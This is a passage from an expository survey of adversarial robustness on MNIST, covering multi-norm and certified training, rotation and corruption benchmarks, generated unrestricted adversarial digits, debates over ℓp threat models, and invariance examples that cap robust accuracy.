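Maini, Wong and Kolter showed in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that better training could remove part of the trade-off. They objected that the max and avg schemes run each attack separately, so no attack can make use of what the others find. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that considers all three distances at every step:

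$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big)\ \text{ for } p\in\{\infty,2,1\},\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\text{the } \delta_p^{t+1}\text{ with the highest loss}$$

Here δᵗ is the change to the image after t steps, v_p is the step that raises the loss fastest for distance p, and Π_p moves the result back within the limit for that distance. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ candidate moves every pixel by 0.01, the ℓ2 candidate moves the image a distance of 0.1 along the gradient, and the ℓ1 candidate divides a total of 0.8 among 5 to 20 pixels. The attack computes the loss for each candidate and starts the next step from the one with the highest loss. All three candidates use the same gradient, so a 100-step attack needs 100 gradients, while the max scheme needs a separate set of gradients for each distance.

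The attack may rarely switch between distances, because switching late from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 would undo most of its progress. A change of 0.3 to every pixel would have to shrink to about 0.01 per pixel to fit an ℓ1 budget of 10.

Maini and colleagues used all three schemes to train networks with the MIT architecture, then attacked the networks on 1,000 test digits with a wide range of methods, mostly with ten restarts. In the first row below, each column gives the score of the network trained only on that column's attack.

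| Training | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That attack only | 90.3% | 70.0% | 69.2% | |
| Avg | 65.2% | 39.2% | 60.1% | 34.9% |
| Max | 51.0% | 52.6% | 61.9% | 42.1% |
| MSD | 62.7% | 65.0% | 67.9% | 58.4% |

MSD comes within 11 points of the 69.2% that a network with no trade-off could reach. It nearly matches the specialised networks against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Most of its shortfall is against ℓ∞ attacks, where it scores 28 points lower than the network trained for them. Its accuracy on unaltered digits is 98.3%.

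The same paper also reports a score of 65.2% for MSD in an attempt to reproduce Tramèr and Boneh's evaluation, compared with the 52.4% they had reported for their max network. That comparison favors MSD because Maini and colleagues ran the attacks without restarts. They said Tramèr and Boneh did not mention any, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 40 restarts for its PGD and SLIDE attacks. The difference matters because MSD's ℓ∞ accuracy was 75.9% in this evaluation and 62.7% in the stronger one. The 16-point lead over the max scheme in the table above is better evidence, since both networks were tested with the same attacks.

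Maini and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing gradient attacks with decision-based ones. The avg network kept 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but only 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack, a clear sign of masking. The MSD network kept 70.4% and 70.7% under the same two attacks. Its ℓ2 results were similar, with 70.2% under PGD and 72.4% under the Boundary Attack.

Maini and colleagues also looked at the first-layer filters and found that networks with many thresholding filters tended to do badly against decision-based attacks. A larger ℓ∞ step during training reduced the number of these filters in the MSD network but hardly changed the max and avg networks. They caution that the number of these filters doesn't reliably predict robustness, and that a network with more of them can still do better.

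MSD was also easier to tune. Across a search over step sizes, about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the max networks reached 40%. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% when tested with gradient attacks alone. To get the max result in the table, Maini and colleagues had to strengthen the ℓ1 attack and stop training after four passes over the data, because further training brought the thresholds back.

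However, every ℓ∞ attack in the evaluation used gradients. Square Attack, which uses none, later did better than gradient attacks on the MIT network, and the MSD network is weakest in ℓ∞. The MSD network's true union accuracy could therefore be noticeably below 58.4%.

### Proofs for several distances

Tramèr and Boneh suggested extending certified training to several distances to avoid masking, though they expected the guarantees to be weak. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) added a training penalty intended to provide provable robustness under all these distances at once, and their tests included MNIST.

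Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, built a training method on interval bounds. For each training image, it finds an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 adversarial example, computes bounds for a small box around each, and trains on whichever gives the higher loss. A further penalty pushes the network to have similar margins under the two distances, because an image counts towards union accuracy only if it is safe under both, and a large margin under one doesn't help if the margin under the other is negative. The method also mixes in the parts of ordinary training updates that point in a similar direction to the certified updates.

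The certified accuracies on MNIST were:

| Training | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1 | ℓ1, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 91.1% | 76.2% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| Full method | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training, the full method nearly doubles union accuracy, while lowering ℓ∞ accuracy by less than three points and accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.7 points. Its 70.5% isn't comparable with MSD's 58.4% because the ℓ2 budget is half as large and the ℓ1 budget is a fifth as large. An ℓ1 budget of 2 lets an attacker flip two pixels completely, whereas the earlier experiments allowed ten.

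The trade-off on MNIST has narrowed but remains. At the original budgets, Tramèr and Boneh's max scheme fell 19 points short of the best specialised networks and MSD fell 11 points short, although the two groups used different attacks. In the certified results, a network that matched the best score in each column could reach 92.1%, almost 22 points more than the full method. Some of that gap may be due to loose proofs, and some to the lack of an ℓ1 term in training, since the network scores lowest on ℓ1.

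More recent work has largely turned to harder image datasets, where joint training still lowers accuracy against some attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) used the max scheme as a baseline for combining ℓ∞ noise with a spatial attack called StAdv. Accuracy fell from 51.4% to 45.0% under noise but rose from 14.9% to 53.7% under the spatial attack, and union accuracy was 40.8%. *S2O* (2026), which penalizes correlations between a network's weights, reports results on CIFAR-10 and four other image datasets but not on MNIST.

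*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured conflicts among 21 attacks. It took a CIFAR-10 network already robust in ℓ∞, trained it for three more passes on one attack at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy under all the others. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change an image's content rather than adding pixel noise, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness.

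## Rotated, corrupted and generated digits

A change to a digit can look slight to a person but be large when measured pixel by pixel. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, in full ink on a blank background, moves one pixel to the side, 20 pixels go from ink to blank and another 20 from blank to ink. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. A thicker stroke gives the same distances because only the columns at its two edges change. Grey edges reduce both distances. If the stroke has a half-strength column on each side, the move changes 80 pixels by 0.5 each, which is 0.5 in ℓ∞ and about 4.5 in ℓ2.

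A robustness score at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 therefore doesn't cover even a one-pixel shift, and neither do the ℓ2 budget of 2 and the ℓ1 budget of 10 from the joint-training experiments. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would cover every shift, but it would also let the attacker replace the digit with any other image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the one-pixel shift as an example of a change that is subtle to people but usually large in every ℓp distance.

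### Searching small rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attacker who may only turn a digit by up to 30° and shift it by up to three pixels along each axis. Three of the authors had also worked on the 2017 MIT network. If a pixel lies at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, the attack moves it to

$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta_u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta_v$$

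where θ is the angle and δ_u and δ_v are the shifts. The new positions seldom fall exactly on the pixel grid, so the attack fills in values by averaging neighbouring pixels. It leaves any uncovered area blank.

An attacker who rotates and shifts a digit chooses only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so a nearly exhaustive search is practical. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per digit. The resulting accuracy is still an upper bound, since a model could classify a digit correctly in all 775 cases and misclassify it at an angle in between, but the angles are only 2° apart.

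The table gives accuracy on MNIST. In the second column, each digit has one random rotation and shift. In the last three, a digit counts as an error if any combination in the search fools the network. The PGD-trained network is similar to the 2017 MIT network but is not the same one.

| Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
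| Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 98.65% | 88.02% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.66% | 98.23% | 95.79% |
| Worst of ten random ones | 99.48% | 99.37% | 99.01% | 98.62% | 97.32% |

Rotating and shifting digits together causes far more errors than doing either alone. On the ordinary network, shifts alone cause errors on 10% of digits and rotations alone on 29%, so at most 39% fail under a single kind of change. The combined search causes errors on 74%, so at least 35% of digits fail only when the attacker rotates and shifts them at once.

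Engstrom and colleagues conclude that pixel robustness and spatial robustness are largely independent. This fits the rotation results, where the PGD-trained network and the ordinary one are about equally accurate. It understates the problem with shifts, where PGD training is associated with a drop in accuracy from 90% to 34%. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain this drop. MNIST digits are all centred, so neither kind of training does much to make a network robust to shifts, but that doesn't explain why the PGD-trained network does worse.

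PGD was a poor attack when Engstrom and colleagues ran it on the angle and the two shifts instead of on the pixels, with 200 steps per digit. It left the ordinary network at 79.84% accuracy and the PGD-trained network at 81.23%, so a researcher with no other attack would have concluded that PGD training helped slightly. Trying ten random combinations of angle and shifts reduced their accuracy to 73.32% and 51.18%, respectively. PGD did poorly because the loss on MNIST, when plotted against angle and shift, has large flat regions, and a search in only three directions has few ways out of them.

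On MNIST the weakness is easy to remove once the trainer knows about it. Adding random rotations and shifts to ordinary training raises accuracy under the full search from 26% to 96%. Training on the worst of ten random combinations, which applies the min-max objective to rotations and shifts, reaches 97%. Engstrom and colleagues reached 98.47% by also training on a wider range and taking a vote among the network's predictions for several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image. These networks don't also have to resist pixel noise, a requirement that lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's joint network.

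### Fifteen corruptions

A rotation attack covers only the changes its designers thought of. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tried to sample more widely by collecting 31 ways to corrupt an image and keeping 15 that were varied and realistic. These include two kinds of random noise, two kinds of blur, four geometric changes, fog, extra brightness, and lines drawn across the digit. They made each corruption severe enough to lower networks' accuracy but mild enough for people to read the digits, which they checked by looking through the images.

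MNIST-C uses the same corrupted test images for every network, so it measures average accuracy under fixed changes rather than accuracy under the worst change. It avoids the problem of weak attacks because it doesn't rely on a search that could fail to find the worst change.

Mu and Gilmer tested an ordinary convolutional network and five defended ones. One defended network was trained on PGD images using the MIT group's method. Two others shared a different design, one trained on PGD images and the other on attacks produced by a generative network. The last two were a capsule network, whose units work in small groups, and Schott and colleagues' ABS model, which redraws the image as each digit. The table shows the corruptions with the largest differences.

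| Corruption | Ordinary | PGD, MIT method | PGD, other design | Generated attacks | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 98.1% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 80.2% | 76.3% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 50.1% | 62.3% | 16.3% | 52.1% |
| Zigzag line | 91.8% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 82.1% | 83.8% | 96.2% |
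| Shift | 56.3% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 58.9% | 63.7% | 50.2% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 82.6% | 78.5% | 62.8% |
| Mean over all tests | 91.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 81.1% | 77.6% | 82.5% |

All five defended networks had lower mean accuracy than the ordinary one. The published means include the unaltered digits as a sixteenth test. Over the 15 corruptions alone, the ordinary network averages 90.7% and the network trained by the MIT method averages 78.8%.

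Brightness, impulse noise, the stripe, fog and the zigzag account for 94% of that 12-point gap. The two networks are within a point of each other on shot noise, both kinds of blur, and shear. Mu and Gilmer suggest pixel thresholds as the cause, which fits this pattern. Extra brightness and fog can lift the whole background past the thresholds, and impulse noise turns scattered blank pixels fully white. Shot noise grows with a pixel's brightness, so it leaves blank pixels blank. Blurring affects only the area around the strokes.

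Thresholds can't explain all the results, because the capsule network also failed on brightness and fog. ABS had no trouble with brightness or impulse noise but classified only 24% of the striped digits correctly. The stripe corruption swaps ink and background in a vertical band through the middle of the image, which leaves something like a thick white bar on most digits. The resulting image may match ABS's drawing of a 1 better than its drawing of the correct digit.

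On one corruption, in which an edge detector replaced each digit with its outline, every defended network except ABS did better than the ordinary one, by 11 to 15 points.

Some of the gap may come from architecture, because the ordinary network's differs from that of each defended network. Mu and Gilmer's summary score also exaggerates the gap. For each corruption, they divide the extra errors of the defended network by those of the ordinary network, then average the ratios. The MIT method comes out 4.5 times as bad as ordinary training. Brightness accounts for 42% of that figure, because it adds only 1.9 points to the ordinary network's error, which pushes the ratio up to 28. The plain mean error is a better guide, and by that measure the three adversarially trained networks make 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary one.

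An attacker who could choose the worst of the 15 corruptions for each digit would lower accuracy at least as much as the single most damaging corruption does. Against such an attacker, the ordinary network's accuracy would be at most 56%, its accuracy on shifted digits, and the MIT method's would be at most 45%, its accuracy on digits with changed brightness. The ordinary network's high mean accuracy across the corruptions therefore does not show that it is robust to an attacker.

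Training on corruptions improved accuracy on those corruptions but, on average, helped little with others. When Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network further on the same corruption they tested, accuracy rose to about 99%. When they trained it on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87%, probably because some of the other corruptions also move the ink, but accuracy on striped digits fell from 91% to 75%.

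### Digits with no starting image

Rotations and corruptions start with a test digit. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) dropped that requirement in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label people give and f(x) is the classifier's label. The definition doesn't include a distance because there is no original image to measure from.

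To produce such images, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on MNIST. A GAN consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish those images from real ones, with the two trained against each other. Their generator g takes a label y and a list of m random numbers z, called the latent code, and outputs an image g(z, y). An auxiliary classifier c checks that the image matches the label. Changing z changes the slant, thickness and shape of the digit.

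The attack searches over z rather than over pixels. To make a digit that people read as s and the attacked network labels t, it starts from a random code z⁰ and uses gradients to minimise

$$-\log f\big(t\mid g(z,s)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-r,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c\big(s\mid g(z,s)\big)$$

The first term falls as the attacked network becomes more confident in the wrong label t. The second term keeps the code near its random start by penalizing each number in it for any distance it moves beyond r. With r = 0.1, moving a number from 0.50 to 0.75 adds a penalty of 0.15 before weighting. Without this term, every search for the same digit might end at the same image. The last term favours images that the auxiliary classifier still labels s. This classifier substitutes for a human reader during the search, on the assumption that it makes different mistakes from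 the attacked network.

That assumption could fail, so Song and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Five workers labelled each image, with an option for images that showed no clear digit, and the majority answer became the label. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

They attacked the MIT network with 100 images for each pair of source and target digits. They also attacked two networks certified at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, one from Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and one from Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. For these two, they used 1,000 images per digit and counted any wrong label as a success.

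| Attacked network | Generated images that succeeded | Success of pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MIT network | 85.2% | 10.4% at ε = 0.3, best public result |
| Raghunathan's certified network | 86.6% | at most 35.0% at ε = 0.1 |
| Kolter and Wong's certified network | 88.8% | at most 5.8% at ε = 0.1 |

The two columns measure different things. The search continues until the attacked network gives a wrong label, so the network misclassifies every image in the count. People recognised 85.2% of those images as the intended digit. The attack can therefore make plenty of readable digits that the MIT network gets wrong, but the 85.2% is not the share of newly written digits that the network would misclassify. The paper doesn't attack an ordinary MNIST network for comparison, so we can't tell from this result whether adversarial training made the attack easier or harder.

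People accepted only 48% and 57% of the generated 1s as real 1s in the attacks on the two certified networks, while they accepted nearly all the 8s. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to vary it that still look like a 1.

None of this breaks the certificates, as Song and colleagues point out, because the generated digits lie outside the regions that the certificates cover.

Song and colleagues found that other networks correctly classified most of the confirmed images that had fooled the MIT network. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 95.1% of them correctly, and Kolter and Wong's network classified 84.3%. The errors found by the search are therefore largely specific to the MIT network. Letting the attack add noise of up to 0.3 per pixel didn't improve its success against the MIT network, but the resulting images fooled the ordinary network more often,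 lowering its accuracy to 78.3%.

Song and colleagues also tested whether their generated digits look more natural than pixel attacks of similar strength. PGD needed ε = 0.31 to reach an 86% success rate against Raghunathan's network. When people saw one of those PGD images beside a real digit, they identified the PGD image 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the generated digits. Guessing would give 50%.

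### Generated attacks on photographs

Recent attacks of this kind mostly target classifiers for photographs and use diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image appears. *VENOM* (2025) uses the same definition of an unrestricted adversarial example and attributes the switch to the poor image quality and low success rates of GAN-based attacks, especially on ImageNet.

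*ScoreAdv* (2025) builds its attack into a diffusion model's denoising process. After each step produces a slightly cleaner image, the attack nudges that image along the target classifier's gradient towards the chosen wrong label. Later denoising steps can smooth out any unnatural-looking changes.

Adversarially trained classifiers for photographs are also vulnerable to attacks outside the pixel budget, though the available figures are for transferred images. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) compares attacks by making images against one substitute network and testing them on defended networks, of the kind usually trained on ImageNet. SAE, an older attack in the comparison, fooled the four adversarially trained networks on 20% to 39% of images, against error rates of 3% to 9% without an attack. The paper concludes that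 defences against ℓp attacks remain ineffective against unrestricted ones. This conclusion is too strong for SAE, since most of its images failed, but a white-box version could do better.

A higher success rate means little if the attack has changed what the picture shows, and checking for this takes as much work as it did for digits. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure for human evaluation, with 50 annotations for each of three diffusion-based attacks.

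Defences have stayed close to the 2017 recipe. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that competitive entries on the RobustBench leaderboard still rely on adversarial training. The paper uses a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal and defines adversarial robustness in terms of imperceptible perturbations.

### Would a real attacker keep to the budget?

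Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on small perturbations has little to do with security. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

- an altered version of a given image that nobody can tell from the original
- an altered version of a given image, with any change that keeps its content
- any input that wouldn't make a person suspicious
- any input that carries a required payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email
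- anything at all

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop or re-film the picture, because their viewers will put up with visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to preserve. The usual example of a subtly altered stop sign is also weak, since anyone who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

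They then tested the MIT network against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. One attack could change any background pixel more than two pixels away from strong ink, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the digit at a random angle, trying new angles until the network misclassified it. This took a median of six tries and used no gradients or knowledge of the network. The background changes were so large that any ℓp budget wide enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so improving robust accuracy under such a budget could not be expected to stop them.

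An even simpler attacker submits unmodified test digits until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training made the classifier less secure against this attack. The MIT network misclassifies 1.2% of the digits, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary network, so the attacker needs about 83 tries on average instead of 125.

Researchers who defend small budgets accept much of this. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model highly limited but value it because it is well defined. They argue that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. *RobustBench* (2020) calls robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls it a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. The two sides overlap, since Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both Gilmer's paper and Carlini's.

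The argument from failure is sound for an attacker who can make every change the budget allows and others too, because that attacker can copy any successful pixel attack. Accuracy then can't be higher than it was under the budget, provided that no change within the budget alters the digit itself. But many realistic attackers can't set individual pixels. Someone who tilts a page in front of a camera can rotate a digit but can't add a chosen pattern of 0.3 to its background. Ordinary MNIST networks score 0% at ε = 0.3 but did better than PGD-trained ones on shifts and on MNIST-C. For an attacker limited to those changes, ranking the networks by ℓ∞ score puts them in the wrong order.

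Calling ℓp robustness a minimum requirement also suggests that meeting it is a step towards broader robustness. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that ℓp robustness can improve robustness to other changes, and Mu and Gilmer note that adversarial training does help on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, the network met the requirement largely through thresholds that made it more fragile to other changes. The training method did carry over. Mangal and colleagues point out that one can limit an angle as easily as a change to a pixel, and Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-ten training, which does this, was very successful.

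Gilmer and colleagues' own argument has gaps. They describe their attack scenarios as sketches, and their failure to find a system that fits the standard rules doesn't prove that none exists. Their preferred attackers are also hard to test against, because nobody has a formula for "the same content", and Mangal and colleagues doubt that one is possible. A second network could check whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker could fool it and the classifier together. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest testing on kinds of change that the defender left out of training. In Mu and Gilmer's version of that test, training on all the other corruptions gained only 1.3 points, so the test is not easy to pass.

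In a separate passage of the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much a small rise in ordinary errors matters, and argues that the choice of network should depend on how often attackers are present and what they do. Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker who uses PGD at ε = 0.3. Based on the MIT figures, the ordinary network's overall accuracy is roughly 99.2% × (1 − p), and the PGD-trained network's is roughly 98.8% × (1 − p) + 89.3% × p. The PGD-trained network is better once p exceeds about 0.45%, or one input in 220. If the attacker searches rotations and shifts instead, the ordinary network is better at every value of p, because Engstrom and colleagues found it more accurate both with and without the attack.

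## Small changes that turn one digit into another

Rotated and generated digits exceed the pixel budget but keep their meaning, while a change within the budget can turn one digit into another. A network that still gives its original answer after such a change is wrong, but MNIST robustness scores count that answer as correct.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) made small changes that turned one digit into another and used the resulting images to test robust MNIST networks. The same five researchers, with Florian Tramèr as first author, extended the work in 2020 by adding larger changes, digits that one of them edited by hand, and a test of Zhang and colleagues' certified network.

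### Too sensitive or too invariant

Let O(x) be the label that people give an image x. Take a test digit x that a network f labels correctly, and an altered version x* within distance ε of it. The altered image can expose two kinds of error:

- A sensitivity adversarial example changes the network's answer although people still see the same digit, so f(x*) ≠ f(x) and O(x*) = O(x).
- An invariance adversarial example changes what people see although the network's answer stays the same, so f(x*) = f(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x). People must read the new image as a definite digit, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count.

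PGD searches only for sensitivity examples. The distance limit makes invariance examples interesting. Without it, an attacker could replace an 8 with any ordinary test digit that the network mistakes for an 8.

A network that labels every image "1" has no sensitivity examples, but it misclassifies every readable digit other than a 1. Jacobsen and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which a classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. Their classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and it still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right. An attacker can move an inner point to the outer sphere by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still labels it "inner". An attacker can also shrink the other 490 coordinates of an outer point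 and enlarge the ignored ten, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier now labels it "inner". Both errors occur because the classifier ignores those ten coordinates, but a test for sensitivity alone would find no errors for points on the inner sphere.

For a digit x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert:\ O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

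where ⊥ stands for images that people can't read as any digit. A budget is safe for x if it is smaller than ε*(x). The safe limit varies from digit to digit, and Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others.

### Why one budget cannot prevent both errors

A distance agrees perfectly with human judgement if, for every image x, all images with the same label are closer to x than any image with a different label. The ℓp distances fail this test. For example, moving a one-pixel-wide stroke sideways by one pixel is a change of 1 in ℓ∞, but people still see the same digit. If a change of 0.3 to the same image is enough to make people read a different digit, then ℓ∞ places that different digit closer to the original than the shifted copy.

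With a budget below 0.3, training doesn't require the network to recognise the shifted digit, so the network may get it wrong, although it may still happen to recognise it. With a budget of 1, a network that meets the robustness requirement has to give the original label to the image that people now read differently. This error is certain, because a network that is robust beyond ε*(x) is by definition wrong on some altered image.

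A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could store a single example of each digit and label any new image by the nearest example. The label would always be right, because a stored 3 is closer to every other 3 than a stored 8 is. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define a perfectly aligned distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

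The lemma is about alignment, which requires every conceivable 3 to be closer to a given 3 than any other digit is. A robustness test can be useful without alignment, because it needs only a region that contains many of the harmless changes and none of the label-changing ones. An imperfect distance might provide such a region.

### Making the altered digits

The automated attack looks for a digit of another class that already resembles the original:

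1. Take the training digits with other labels, and make copies rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to six pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
2. Choose the copy that is closest to the original test digit. For ℓ∞, choose only among suitable target digits, such as 4s and 7s when the original is a 1.
3. Move the original's pixels towards that copy, as far as the budget allows.

At ε = 0.3, an attack can darken blank background to at most 0.3 and fade a full-ink stroke to no less than 0.7, so a new stroke can be at most 43% as dark as the one it is meant to replace. At ε = 0.4, it can be two-thirds as dark. Turning one digit into another this way works best when the two digits already share most of their ink.

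The ℓ0 version can replace pixels completely but is designed to replace few of them. It marks the pixels that differ by more than 0.5, groups them into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. It then uses a generative network to pick the most convincing result. In one example, an 8 and a 3 differed in three clusters, and changing one cluster was enough to turn one digit into the other. On average, this step halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images had a mean of 25.9 changed pixels.

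Tramèr and colleagues made their images without using the network under attack. Because human labels are expensive, they made one set and tested every classifier on it. An attack designed for a particular network might find more errors.

One of the authors also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An altered digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new label.

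| Change | Made by | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | Algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The gap between the last two rows shows how much the algorithm misses. At 0.4, a person with an image editor could turn most digits into other digits, so the automated figures probably understate how many an attacker could change.

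The 21% also needs some caution because its source is inconsistent. Jacobsen and colleagues report the same 21% in a table, but their text says that people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images and on the old label for 74. Their ℓ0 figures also differ, with 55% in the table and 48 images in the text. The 2020 paper uses 55 in its text too, alongside 34 unchanged and 18 undecided images, but these add up to 107 rather than the 100 that 48 would give.

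55 and 21 are probably the numbers of images where the new label merely got the most votes. Both papers also used that rule to select images for testing networks. If so, 14 images meet the 70% rule at ε = 0.3.

The number of votes per image also seems small. Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, which gives 2,000 judgements. If the description covers the whole 2020 study, the 300 automated images and at least 50 handmade ones received fewer than six judgements each on average, so a single vote could decide whether an image passes the 70% threshold.

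### A ceiling on robust accuracy

These counts limit how high a robustness score should be. Suppose a classifier always agrees with people. If some change within the budget makes people read a test digit differently, the classifier changes its answer too, and the benchmark counts an error. For such a classifier,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ 1-\text{share of test digits with } \varepsilon^*(x)\le\varepsilon$$

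If changes of at most 0.3 per pixel lead people to relabel 21 of 100 digits, a classifier that always agrees with them can have a robust accuracy of at most about 79%. The MIT network scored 89.3% in the 2017 test and 88.50% under AutoAttack. Neither paper states the 79% limit, which follows from their counts and the definition of robust accuracy.

The estimate of the ceiling is imprecise because the sample has only 100 digits. The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 100 is about 14% to 30%, which puts the ceiling between 70% and 86%, below the MIT network's score. The stricter count of 14 gives a ceiling of 86%, with an interval from 78% to 91%, which includes the MIT network's score. The handmade digits suggest a lower ceiling of 74%, with an interval from about 60% to 84%, but there are only 50 of them.

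The MIT network's true robust accuracy could also be lower than 88.50%, but certified accuracy is a proven lower bound. The best certified networks at ε = 0.3 reach about 94%, which is above the ceiling even with the stricter count and its margin of error. If 94% of digits have a certificate and people would relabel 21% of all digits after some change within the budget, at least 15% of digits are in both groups. The network must misclassify some altered version of each of those digits.

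At ε = 0.4, sampling error hardly matters. If the handmade digits are typical, a classifier that always agrees with people can score at most about 12% (interval 6% to 24%). Tramèr and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' network, which has certificates for at least 87% of the test set, on all 100 automated images at this budget. The network gave the original label for 96% of them and agreed with people on 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade digits.

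Most of the 63% comes from images on which the attack failed, meaning that people kept the original label. People relabelled 37 of the 100 images, so a network that repeated every original label would agree with them on about 63. This network gave only four images a label different from the original, so it matched people on at most four of the 37. The 12% likewise equals the share of handmade digits that people didn't relabel.

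The ceiling depends on what counts as an error. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions in common use. A "prediction change" is any new answer, a "corrupted instance" error is an answer that differs from the original image's label, and an "error region" error is an answer that differs from the altered image's own label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes another, which ignores any change that alters the label people would give. For a 3 that someone has turned into an 8, the definitions give:

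| Definition | Network answers "3" | Network answers "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | correct | error |
| Corrupted instance (usual MNIST score) | correct | error |
| Error region | error | correct |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* | not counted | not counted |

The error-region definition, the main one in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), is the only one here that judges both answers as people would. In practice nobody has labels for all the altered images, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* calls error-region risk typically unmeasurable and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. The rule in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* would remove the ceiling, since a classifier that always agrees with people would score 100%, but a network that ignores every label change could also score 100%.

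### Do robust networks fail by construction?

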